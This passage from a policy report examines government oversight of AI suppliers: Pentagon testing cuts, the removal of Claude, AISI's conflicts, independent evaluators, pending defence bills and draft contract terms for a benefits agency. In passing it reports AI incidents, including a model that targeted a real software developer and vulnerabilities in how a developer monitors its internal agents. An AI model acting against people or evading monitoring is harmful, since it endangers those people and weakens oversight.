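The case is still useful for AI because NASA kept receiving plenty of data after it had lost many of the people who could question it. The notices, summaries and incident reports that agencies get under GSA's AI clause are also "insight" in NASA's sense. AI buyers start from a weaker position in one respect, because NASA owned the shuttle and had once employed enough engineers to check the contractor's work independently, whereas the benefits agency has never trained a frontier model. But the agency can change suppliers more easily,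 and one wrong answer is not usually fatal.

### Two nuclear cases

The US Atomic Energy Commission had an even clearer conflict. From 1954 it had to encourage private companies to build nuclear power plants and also regulate the plants' safety. In the early 1970s, critics accused it of playing down its own scientists' doubts about emergency cooling systems. Congress abolished it in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over civilian safety, while another agency took over research and nuclear weapons.

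Separating regulation from promotion did not change attitudes immediately. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old enthusiasm for promoting nuclear power still influenced the new regulator. This case is closer to a government promoting its AI industry than to one buying AI, because the main buyers of reactors were private utilities, not the Atomic Energy Commission.

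The split also left out the nuclear weapons sites. Private contractors ran them for the Department of Energy, which both ordered the weapons materials and oversaw the contractors' safety. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board as an outside check. The board can inspect the sites and demand information, and the energy secretary must respond publicly to its recommendations. It cannot fine a contractor or order the department to close a plant.

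The department can still try to limit what the board sees. In 2018 it issued an order that restricted the board's access to some information and facilities, and Congress strengthened the board's legal right of access the following year.

The weapons sites are the closest of these older cases to military AI, because the government is the customer, private companies do dangerous work for it, and much of that work is secret. The board shows that people outside the buying department can examine classified work without publishing it. However, its inspectors visit a few government-owned sites that change slowly, while an AI developer owns its models, sells them worldwide and may replace them several times a year.

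### The Pentagon's testers

The Pentagon has its own example of separation in the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created it in 1983, partly because legislators did not trust the armed services to fairly test the weapons they wanted to buy. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian positions from 126 to 30, as Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) says the testing office's budget was cut by almost 80%.

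The office had recovered to 45 positions by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). It oversaw 173 programmes in fiscal 2025, down from 265 the year before. Some of the programmes it dropped had finished testing or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed its attention. Staff told GAO that they each now covered more programmes, often outside their fields. The office also lost its directorate for emerging technologies, but gained units for cyber and space.

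GAO concluded that weapons with undocumented faults were more likely to reach troops, but it did not confirm a case of this happening. GAO also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told DefenseScoop in 2025 that the cuts signalled faster AI adoption without the usual rigorous testing. The cuts relate only fairly indirectly to an office chatbot, which the test office would probably never have examined. They relate more directly to AI inside a weapon or a targeting system, but even there the office's reach was limited, because many fast-track programmes fall outside its formal mandate. In February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on one fast-track route.

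The Pentagon's AI office used to report directly to the deputy secretary, but since 2025 it has been part of the research and engineering organisation that Emil Michael runs. DefenseScoop reports that the office lost many senior leaders and technical staff, and that its chief technology officer's unit no longer exists. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the AI office, says in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the reorganisation allows the office to move much faster.

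Mapes may well be right about speed. But Michael is now responsible for getting AI into use, and in the Anthropic dispute he both negotiated the contract and wrote the risk assessment of the supplier. Someone in his organisation who found a serious fault in a favoured model would be reporting it to the official who wanted the model deployed.

In *Governance as a “Blocker”* (2026), Tillipman argues that Hegseth's January strategy turned oversight from a normal requirement into a negotiable exception. The strategy set up a waiver board just as retirements, buyouts and layoffs were removing the people who could judge which requirements the Pentagon could safely waive. Some requirements surely cause delay without making anything safer, and a waiver board could be a good way to find them. But it would need experts to examine each request and later check whether the waiver had caused harm. In *How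 Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* (2025), Gledhill warned that a defence bill would also roll back testing requirements and reduce the price data that contractors must disclose.

### How dependent was the military on Claude?

By early 2026 many people in the Pentagon did not want to lose Claude. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) describes staff who delayed removing it or expected to return to it once the dispute ended. Some went back to searching data by hand in Excel. Palantir's Maven system used prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The head of one defence contractor estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

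The order to remove Claude within 180 days allowed for dependence on the model by permitting exemptions for critical work with "no viable alternative", according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. On September 11, Vincent reported that the last classified work would move off Anthropic's models by October. The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by October 5, 정 (2026) reported in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, citing the BBC.

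That was about a month late, but much sooner than the contractor's estimate. A large customer can evidently leave one developer if its rivals sell something similar. Leaving all of them is harder, and only a few companies make models this capable. An official who found a dangerous flaw in one of the replacements would have to consider putting everyone through a second move soon after the first.

The Pentagon acted against Anthropic despite depending on it. But it did so because the company had refused a contract term, so the case provides little evidence about whether officials would give up a popular tool because it was unsafe.

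### Britain as partner and tester

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology both promotes AI companies and tests their models. It signed partnerships with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. These agreements are not legally binding and cover matters such as better public services, research and investment in Britain. In January 2026 the department also chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for job seekers on the government's website.

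The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests all three companies' models, is part of this department. The same minister wants the companies to invest and the assistant to succeed, but is also responsible for the institute that may find their models dangerous. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict, although AISI, unlike the commission, has no regulatory powers.

So far AISI has published a lot that its partners probably didn't welcome, including its account of how Mythos 5 targeted a real software developer. The partnerships may even have helped oversight, since they include cooperation with AISI, and companies may share more with a government they trust.

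The published findings cannot show whether AISI has softened or withheld other findings. AISI has no legal power to demand an unreleased model or stop a release, so it has to stay on reasonably good terms with the companies. It would be safer if AISI had a legal right of access to unreleased models and a budget that the department could not easily cut. These protections will matter more as the government buys more from the same developers.

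AISI also mainly oversees developers. It can report that a model gives dangerous advice without knowing whether a British ministry relies on that advice. Parliament, the National Audit Office and the data protection regulator would have to examine the ministry's use of the model.

### What outside bodies can see

In the United States, several bodies can investigate a government contract beyond its written terms. Their powers differ, but most can examine the government's own conduct more easily than a developer's training methods.

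| Body | What it can learn about a developer | What it can learn about the government's use | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | Testimony and documents, by subpoena if necessary | Agency reports and closed briefings | Agencies may report late or leave things out |
| GAO | Records that a law or contract lets it examine | Agencies' spending, staffing and programmes | It can recommend changes but not order them |
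| Inspectors general | Records connected with their agency's contracts | Their own agency's conduct, including much classified work | The president can dismiss them |
| Courts | Evidence in a case that someone brings | Evidence in a case by someone whom the use has harmed | People rarely learn about secret uses |

Inspectors general have produced some of the best evidence about civilian agencies. In June 2026 the inspector general for the Department of Veterans Affairs criticised the department's leaders for not treating VA GPT, an internal chatbot, as a high-impact use. The leaders had compared it to a search engine, an analogy the inspector general called "flawed". Washington Technology's *Disclosure for thee but not for me* (2026) explains that the lower classification allowed the department to avoid the White House's oversight requirements for high-impact uses. A month earlier, the Department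 of Agriculture's inspector general had found inadequate controls on that department's approved AI uses.

President Trump had dismissed both departments' inspectors general in January 2025, along with the Pentagon's. The two civilian offices were evidently still willing to criticise, but their reports do not show what they chose not to investigate.

Congress has had more trouble with the Pentagon. Legislators asked the test office to report within 60 days on how its reorganisation had affected testing. The office missed the deadline and had still not sent the report by May 2026, according to Military Times. GAO later provided some of the missing information. US law also requires prototype agreements worth more than $5 million to let GAO examine the companies' records, with some exceptions.

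Secret surveillance is also hard to challenge in court. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers and activists who brought it could not show that the government was monitoring them. Someone whose movements the government had secretly traced with an AI model would probably have the same difficulty.

Commercial buying can cause trouble even when the government's decision is public. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, agencies must explain the basis of their regulations so that courts can review them. According to the post in the Yale Journal on Regulation, an agency that uses AI to make regulations generally cannot comply with the act if it buys the model under FAR Part 12, because Part 12 does not let it demand enough information about the model. This claim seems too broad, since an agency that used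 a model to sort public comments could check the results and give its own reasons. The argument is much stronger if the agency cannot explain its decision without knowing how the model reached an answer.

Trade secrecy especially limits what the public can learn. In 2019 the Supreme Court made it easier for agencies to withhold companies' confidential business information, by rejecting a requirement to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. A developer's unpublished safety results might qualify for this protection. The agency could also want to withhold them, since poor results would reflect badly on its decision to buy.

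State contracts contain few terms that would help an outsider. The Federation of American Scientists classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from Utah, California and Florida. About 5.3% concerned transparency, including audit rights and reports, an average of slightly less than one per contract. Another 2.4% concerned fairness and accountability. These figures do not measure how much an auditor could find out, because one strong audit clause could be more useful than ten weak ones.

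A bilateral contract can leave Congress and inspectors general with less to examine, even though it cannot take away their powers. A law can require a developer to report an accident to a regulator, whereas under a contract the report usually goes to the customer. If the developer reported leaked medical records to the benefits agency, legislators might not hear about it unless the agency told them.

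### The democratic objection to policy by contract

Tillipman argues that agreements with individual companies lack the public debate, democratic accountability and durability of legislation. She cites OpenAI's surveillance terms, which the company amended in response to public anger, not after a formal legal review. Altman announced the change by posting an internal memo on X. An article in Lawfare similarly warns that buying decisions could gradually replace more accountable ways of making policy as governments hand more work to AI.

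A defender of contracts could reply that elected leaders appoint the officials who sign them and that Congress funds them. Legislation is also slow. Without OpenAI's amendment, the Pentagon would have had one fewer restriction on using the company's models to analyse purchased data about Americans, and Congress had not provided a substitute.

This is a good argument for using contracts while legislators deliberate, but a poor one for letting the parties settle lasting questions in private. People the government might monitor take no part in the negotiation, and both parties may prefer vague wording that lets them announce a deal. The public could object to OpenAI's first terms only because the company chose to publish some of them.

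But contract policy can be made in public. GSA revised its AI clause in response to public comments, while the Pentagon negotiated its agreements one company at a time. Much of the objection that contract policy is undemocratic is therefore about secrecy, which agencies could address by publishing standard terms for comment. Publishing the terms would not make them last, because GSA can withdraw its clause without a vote in Congress, and a limit on domestic surveillance that exists only in a contract ends with that contract.

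## Which contract designs could keep both control and independence?

A limit on surveillance would last longer if Congress wrote it into law, and there would be less to fight over in each negotiation. *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Castro, 2026) proposes that Congress set the boundaries of military AI, that the Pentagon explain how people will control and audit the systems, and that purchasing rules follow both. Castro, who works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, accepts that the military may refuse a product and a company may refuse a use, but he does not think a cabinet secretary and a chief executive should settle those boundaries on their own. Without action from Congress and the Pentagon, he warns, companies may leave the government market or weaken their safeguards to stay in it.

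Contracts would still be needed to put legal requirements into practice. For example, if a law required that an operator be able to stop an autonomous weapon, the contract could require a stop control and make the supplier show, in 50 trials before payment, that ordinary soldiers can use it.

Congress has already tried something similar for security. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, part of the annual series of laws that set defence policy, required the Pentagon to write security standards for AI systems, covering risks such as insider threats and poisoned training data, and to apply them to contractors that develop or host AI. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, note that the Pentagon must weigh these standards against how much they would slow AI down. Given Hegseth's emphasis on speed, they think Congress may have to press the department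 to take the risks seriously. If it does, the law could affect how developers protect their models, which few contract terms do.

### What the pending bills would do

The House and Senate versions of the NDAA for fiscal year 2027 both contain rules on military AI, but the Senate's are much more detailed. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate version would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a system, and that the system keep records of how it selected targets. The House version would mainly order the Pentagon to rewrite its own policy within a year. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised the House draft for failing to strengthen human control of autonomous weapons.

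| Bill | Main AI terms | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate defence bill (S. 4784) | Human control and testing of weapons, a record of incidents, and bans on three uses | Approved in committee in June; a vote to begin debate failed on July 14 |
| House defence bill (H.R. 8800) | A new policy on autonomous weapons and a programme for reporting AI incidents | Passed by the House on July 22 |
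| RAIDA Act (Coons and Reed) | Certification and testing of AI-enabled weapons | Not passed separately, but the Senate defence bill largely follows it |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act (Kelly) | Weapons that people can understand and control | Not passed separately, but the Senate defence bill includes substantial parts |
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | Bans on three uses, with a waiver for autonomous weapons | Not passed separately, but the Senate defence bill has the same bans without the waiver |
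| HALO Act (Schiff) | An accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements | Not passed |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | Audits, monitoring and a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons | Not passed, and the Senate defence bill omits the ban on nuclear targeting |

The three banned uses are launching nuclear weapons, certain kinds of domestic surveillance, and lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), from Senator Slotkin's office, argues that people must keep making some decisions however good the AI becomes. The bans would not stop a model from recommending targets to a person. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) points out that the bans do not cover most AI likely to affect civilians in war, which depends on weaker safeguards such as training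 and testing. The Senate text is also less specific about domestic surveillance than rival bills, so it might not settle a dispute over location data bought from a broker.

Legislation is slow, and an unrelated dispute can stop it. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer cited military action against Iran and the size of the defence budget when the Senate refused to begin debate in July. Committee staff have been negotiating a compromise. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) explains that if Congress does not pass one by January 3, 2027, both defence bills expire and the work starts again. The separate bills would also expire then.

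That would not necessarily end the effort. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Jack Reed, a sponsor of the RAIDA Act, is in line to chair the Senate committee that writes the defence bill. President Trump could still veto a bill he thought restricted the Pentagon too much. A law could also become outdated quickly, so Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules might expire after one or two years unless Congress renews them.

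The case for a statute is strongest for surveillance and autonomous weapons, where one company's refusal cannot bind its rivals. But agencies will sign many contracts before any of this is settled, and better terms in those contracts can help with testing, disclosure and disputes. Such terms would still be needed after a statute passed.

### An evaluator that the buyer does not choose

An office that has promised to deploy a model quickly has a reason to choose a lenient evaluator, as does the model's developer. Last year's defence law only partly dealt with this. It ordered a team to assess the Pentagon's major AI systems, but put the team under the department's chief AI office, which had arranged the four prototype agreements. The assessments are not due until January 2028 and cover only systems with at least 500 users a year, which could exclude a powerful model used by a small unit.

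A contract could instead set aside 2% of its price, or $200,000 of a $10 million contract, for an audit office outside the agency. That office would choose the evaluator and pay it the same fee whatever it found. Brundage and colleagues call for payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. These rules should also cover auditors' ties to the agency and moves between auditing and the agency, because an evaluator hoping for a government job could be as lenient as one hoping for work from the developer.

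The evaluator would also need enough access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving evaluators access similar to that of a developer's own safety staff. In March 2026 one employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Evaluators later spent six days investigating an incident at OpenAI, but could not query the model involved. The contract should therefore specify what the evaluator may see, and require the developer to give a reason for any refusal.

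Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers may fear losing trade secrets or exposing legal problems, and that hosting evaluators takes staff time. They suggest vetting evaluators, limiting what they can take away and using standard agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators, so asking for access is now realistic. An integrator could not grant this access, so the government would also need an agreement with the developer.

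Officials who want new models within 30 days would probably object to the delay. An evaluator who already works inside the developer could shorten it by starting tests before release. The audit office would also need its own experts to choose a competent evaluator, and a contract cannot provide those experts.

### Public terms and a classified annex

To help outsiders judge whether a use restriction is enforceable, a disclosure rule could require the agency to publish, within 30 days of signing:

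- the supplier and the type of contract;
- the prohibited uses, and who decides whether a use is prohibited;
- whether the government can override a technical safeguard.

Last year's defence law offers a model for AI contracts. When the Pentagon waives its autonomous weapons policy, it must send the defence committees an unclassified notice within 30 days, giving the reason and the expected duration. Sensitive details can go in a classified annex. An AI contract could require similar notices, with the main notice open to the public. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a similar rule for records of important AI decisions, under which officials may classify what a record contains but not the fact that it exists.

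Publishing these facts would have few drawbacks. The military might object that an enemy could learn from a list of prohibited uses what its systems will not do, and some limits would belong in the annex. Both parties might also write vaguer terms if they expected criticism, but legislators could still use vague public terms to see where to ask questions.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, has pressed Congress for more transparency about AI companies' dealings with the Pentagon, Axios reports. The Senate defence bill has a section on reporting "other transaction agreements", the type the Pentagon used for its AI prototypes. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, says he wants to examine contracts with private companies.

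Legislators may have trouble getting answers directly from suppliers. Defense Daily's *AI-Focused Defense Firms Increase Lobbying Expenditures by More Than 60 Percent* reports that President Trump has told federal contractors to notify the White House about requests from Congress and work with it on handling them. A legal duty to send each contract's terms to the committees by a fixed date would let legislators rely less on these requests.

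### Several suppliers and tested exit plans

An agency with a second supplier can suspend a faulty model more easily, and it has less reason to punish a company that refuses to allow a particular use. The Senate defence bill would require competition for AI and cloud services, favour technology that works with several vendors and stop contractors from training commercial products on Pentagon information. *Executive Summary of the FY 27 NDAA (Website)*, from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, reports that these terms come from a separate bill by Warren and the Republican Eric Schmitt. A related House proposal would put such requirements into contracts with cloud companies and model developers, according to *Protecting AI and Cloud in Defense Competition Act*, from Representative Fallon's office.

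An agency with contracts for two models may still depend on one of them, because prompts and software written for one model may fail on another. The agency could run one ordinary day's work on the backup every three months, then fix whatever broke. It would have to pay for a second set of connections and tests, and might lose a discount for buying everything from one company. A supplier whose customers find it hard to leave has a commercial reason to oppose a requirement for such tests.

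This design protects the government's control better than it protects a provider's independence. A company can refuse with less fear of causing a crisis, but it also has less bargaining power because officials can move the work to a rival that raises fewer objections.

### A right to decline, with notice and a handover

An "any lawful use" term leaves a provider that objects to a new use with two poor choices. It can accept the use or break the contract. A narrower right to decline could be worded like this:

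> The provider may decline a new kind of use within 20 days of learning about it, and must give its reasons in writing. It may withdraw from an existing use with 180 days' notice, but must keep that use running and help with the handover during the notice period. All other uses continue. The agency may not count a decision to decline as poor performance.

None of the current bills appears to include such a term. The notice period would partly address the Pentagon's complaint that a supplier could stop a mission halfway. It might still be too short, because the department took about seven months to stop using Claude after ordering its removal. A provider would also have to spend half a year supporting a use it strongly objected to.

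Officials could object that the term would let a company block a use, contrary to NSPM-11. A provider might also decline many uses just to negotiate a higher price. The contract could discourage this by letting a provider decline only for a safety or ethical reason, although a determined company could usually come up with one.

The promise not to punish the provider is the weakest part. A contracting officer probably could not waive the defence secretary's power to exclude a supplier under FASCSA. Congress would have to amend that law so that openly declining a use, with proper notice, did not count as a supply-chain risk. Without that change, a company could follow the contract and still lose its business with other contractors.

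### Protection for staff who report violations

A provider's engineers may be the only outsiders who see an agency break a use limit. Federal law protects contractors' employees who report certain serious wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general, but it may not protect those who report a use that is legal but prohibited by the contract.

The contract could name an inspector general and cleared committee staff as lawful recipients of such reports, including classified ones. It could also bar the provider from retaliating against the employee and the agency from asking the provider to remove the employee from the project. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that an outside supervisor hold the names of people who challenge a decision, so that junior staff can object without facing reprisals. Gizmodo reports that Schiff's HALO Act would also protect whistleblowers.

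Investigating mistaken reports would take time, and security officials may worry about leaks. A clear official channel should make leaks less likely, because an employee with nowhere safe to report is more likely to go to a journalist. Protecting employees who report would do little if the agency kept the provider's staff away from sensitive work.

### Payment for evidence that others can check

An agency could pay for a list of specific safety claims instead of a safety report, which can be long and still prove nothing. Each claim would come with the test questions, model version, settings and results that another team needs to repeat the test. Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be reproducible where possible and auditors to choose their own measures. They also recommend requiring government suppliers to carry explicit insurance for AI risks, which would give insurers a reason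 to check the evidence.

Suppose a provider submits 200 claims and 20 of them are false. If the evaluator picks 20 at random and repeats the tests, it has about an 89% chance of finding at least one false claim. If it finds one, the agency could withhold the whole payment until the provider corrects the list. Testing a random sample is much cheaper than repeating all 200 tests, and the provider cannot know which claims to prepare carefully.

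The agency should pay the same for a reproducible bad result as for a good one, and decide separately whether the model is safe enough to use. Otherwise a provider that finds a fault loses money by reporting it. Providers could object that detailed test questions reveal their methods or help attackers. The evaluator could keep those questions private and publish only the claims tested and whether each one passed.

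### A draft contract for benefits casework

Suppose our benefits agency now wants a model to help caseworkers decide claims. The provider trains the model itself, so there is no integrator. A short agreement might contain these terms.

| Subject | Draft term |
|---|---|
| Allowed uses | Caseworkers may use the model to summarise files, find the relevant rules and suggest a decision. A named caseworker must decide every claim. The agency may not use the model to search for fraud among people who are not under investigation. A new use begins only when both sides agree in writing. |
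| Model updates | The provider gives 30 days' notice of a new model and keeps the old one available until the new one passes the agency's tests, for up to 90 days. It may make an urgent security repair at once, but must explain it within two working days. It may not loosen a safeguard without the agency's consent. |
| Independent testing | An outside audit office chooses and pays the evaluator from 2% of the contract price. The evaluator may see the provider's internal tests of this model and publishes a report every quarter. The provider may correct factual errors and remove trade secrets, but may not remove a finding because it is unfavourable. |
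| Disagreement | Either side may send a dispute to an independent adjudicator, who must decide within ten working days. A new use waits for the decision. An existing use continues unless the evaluator finds a risk of serious harm to claimants. Staff on both sides may report a violation to the inspector general without punishment. |
| Exit | Either side may leave with 180 days' notice. The provider keeps the service running at the agreed price and helps with the handover. The agency exports its records every month and runs one day's work on a backup model every quarter. |

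GSA's standard clause already covers some of this, including data export and notice of a new model. The agency would have to negotiate the rest. It would give up its right to terminate immediately for convenience, which a contracting officer may be unwilling or unable to accept, and it would have to let someone else choose the evaluator. The provider could no longer change its model whenever it likes, and it would have to support a use for months after objecting to it.

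The ban on loosening safeguards has drawbacks for both sides. A filter that wrongly blocks questions about disabled claimants would stay in place until the agency approved the repair. An automatic exception for mistaken blocks would avoid that delay, but it would let the provider decide what counted as a mistake.

### Uninterrupted service or a right to leave

Now suppose the provider discovers that most caseworkers approve the model's suggestion within seconds, and thinks the model is in effect deciding the claims. The agency replies that a named person signs each one. The adjudicator agrees with the agency, so the provider decides to leave.

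The agency handles 1,000 claims a day with the model and could handle 400 without it. If replacing the model takes 180 days and the provider can withdraw it on shorter notice, the agency will handle 600 fewer claims a day until the replacement is ready. A longer notice period would shorten that gap by requiring the provider to keep supplying the model after it has decided to withdraw.

| Notice period | Claims decided in the way the provider objects to | Unprocessed claims when the replacement arrives |
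|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 10,000 | 102,000 |
| 90 days | 90,000 | 54,000 |
| 180 days | 180,000 | 0 |

A short notice period protects the provider's right to withdraw, but could leave tens of thousands of people waiting for money they need for rent. With a long one, the service keeps running, but the provider has to take part in decisions it considers unsafe. The draft uses the long period because claimants cannot get their benefits elsewhere. Ten days could be reasonable in a contract for an optional tool, such as one that drafts press releases.

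If the agency had a tested backup and could switch to it in 30 days, the provider could leave after 30,000 disputed claims without causing a backlog. But the replacement model would handle claims the same way, with the same hurried caseworkers. The first provider would have kept its independence, and claimants would be no safer unless the agency changed how its caseworkers reviewed claims, either by choice or because a law required it.
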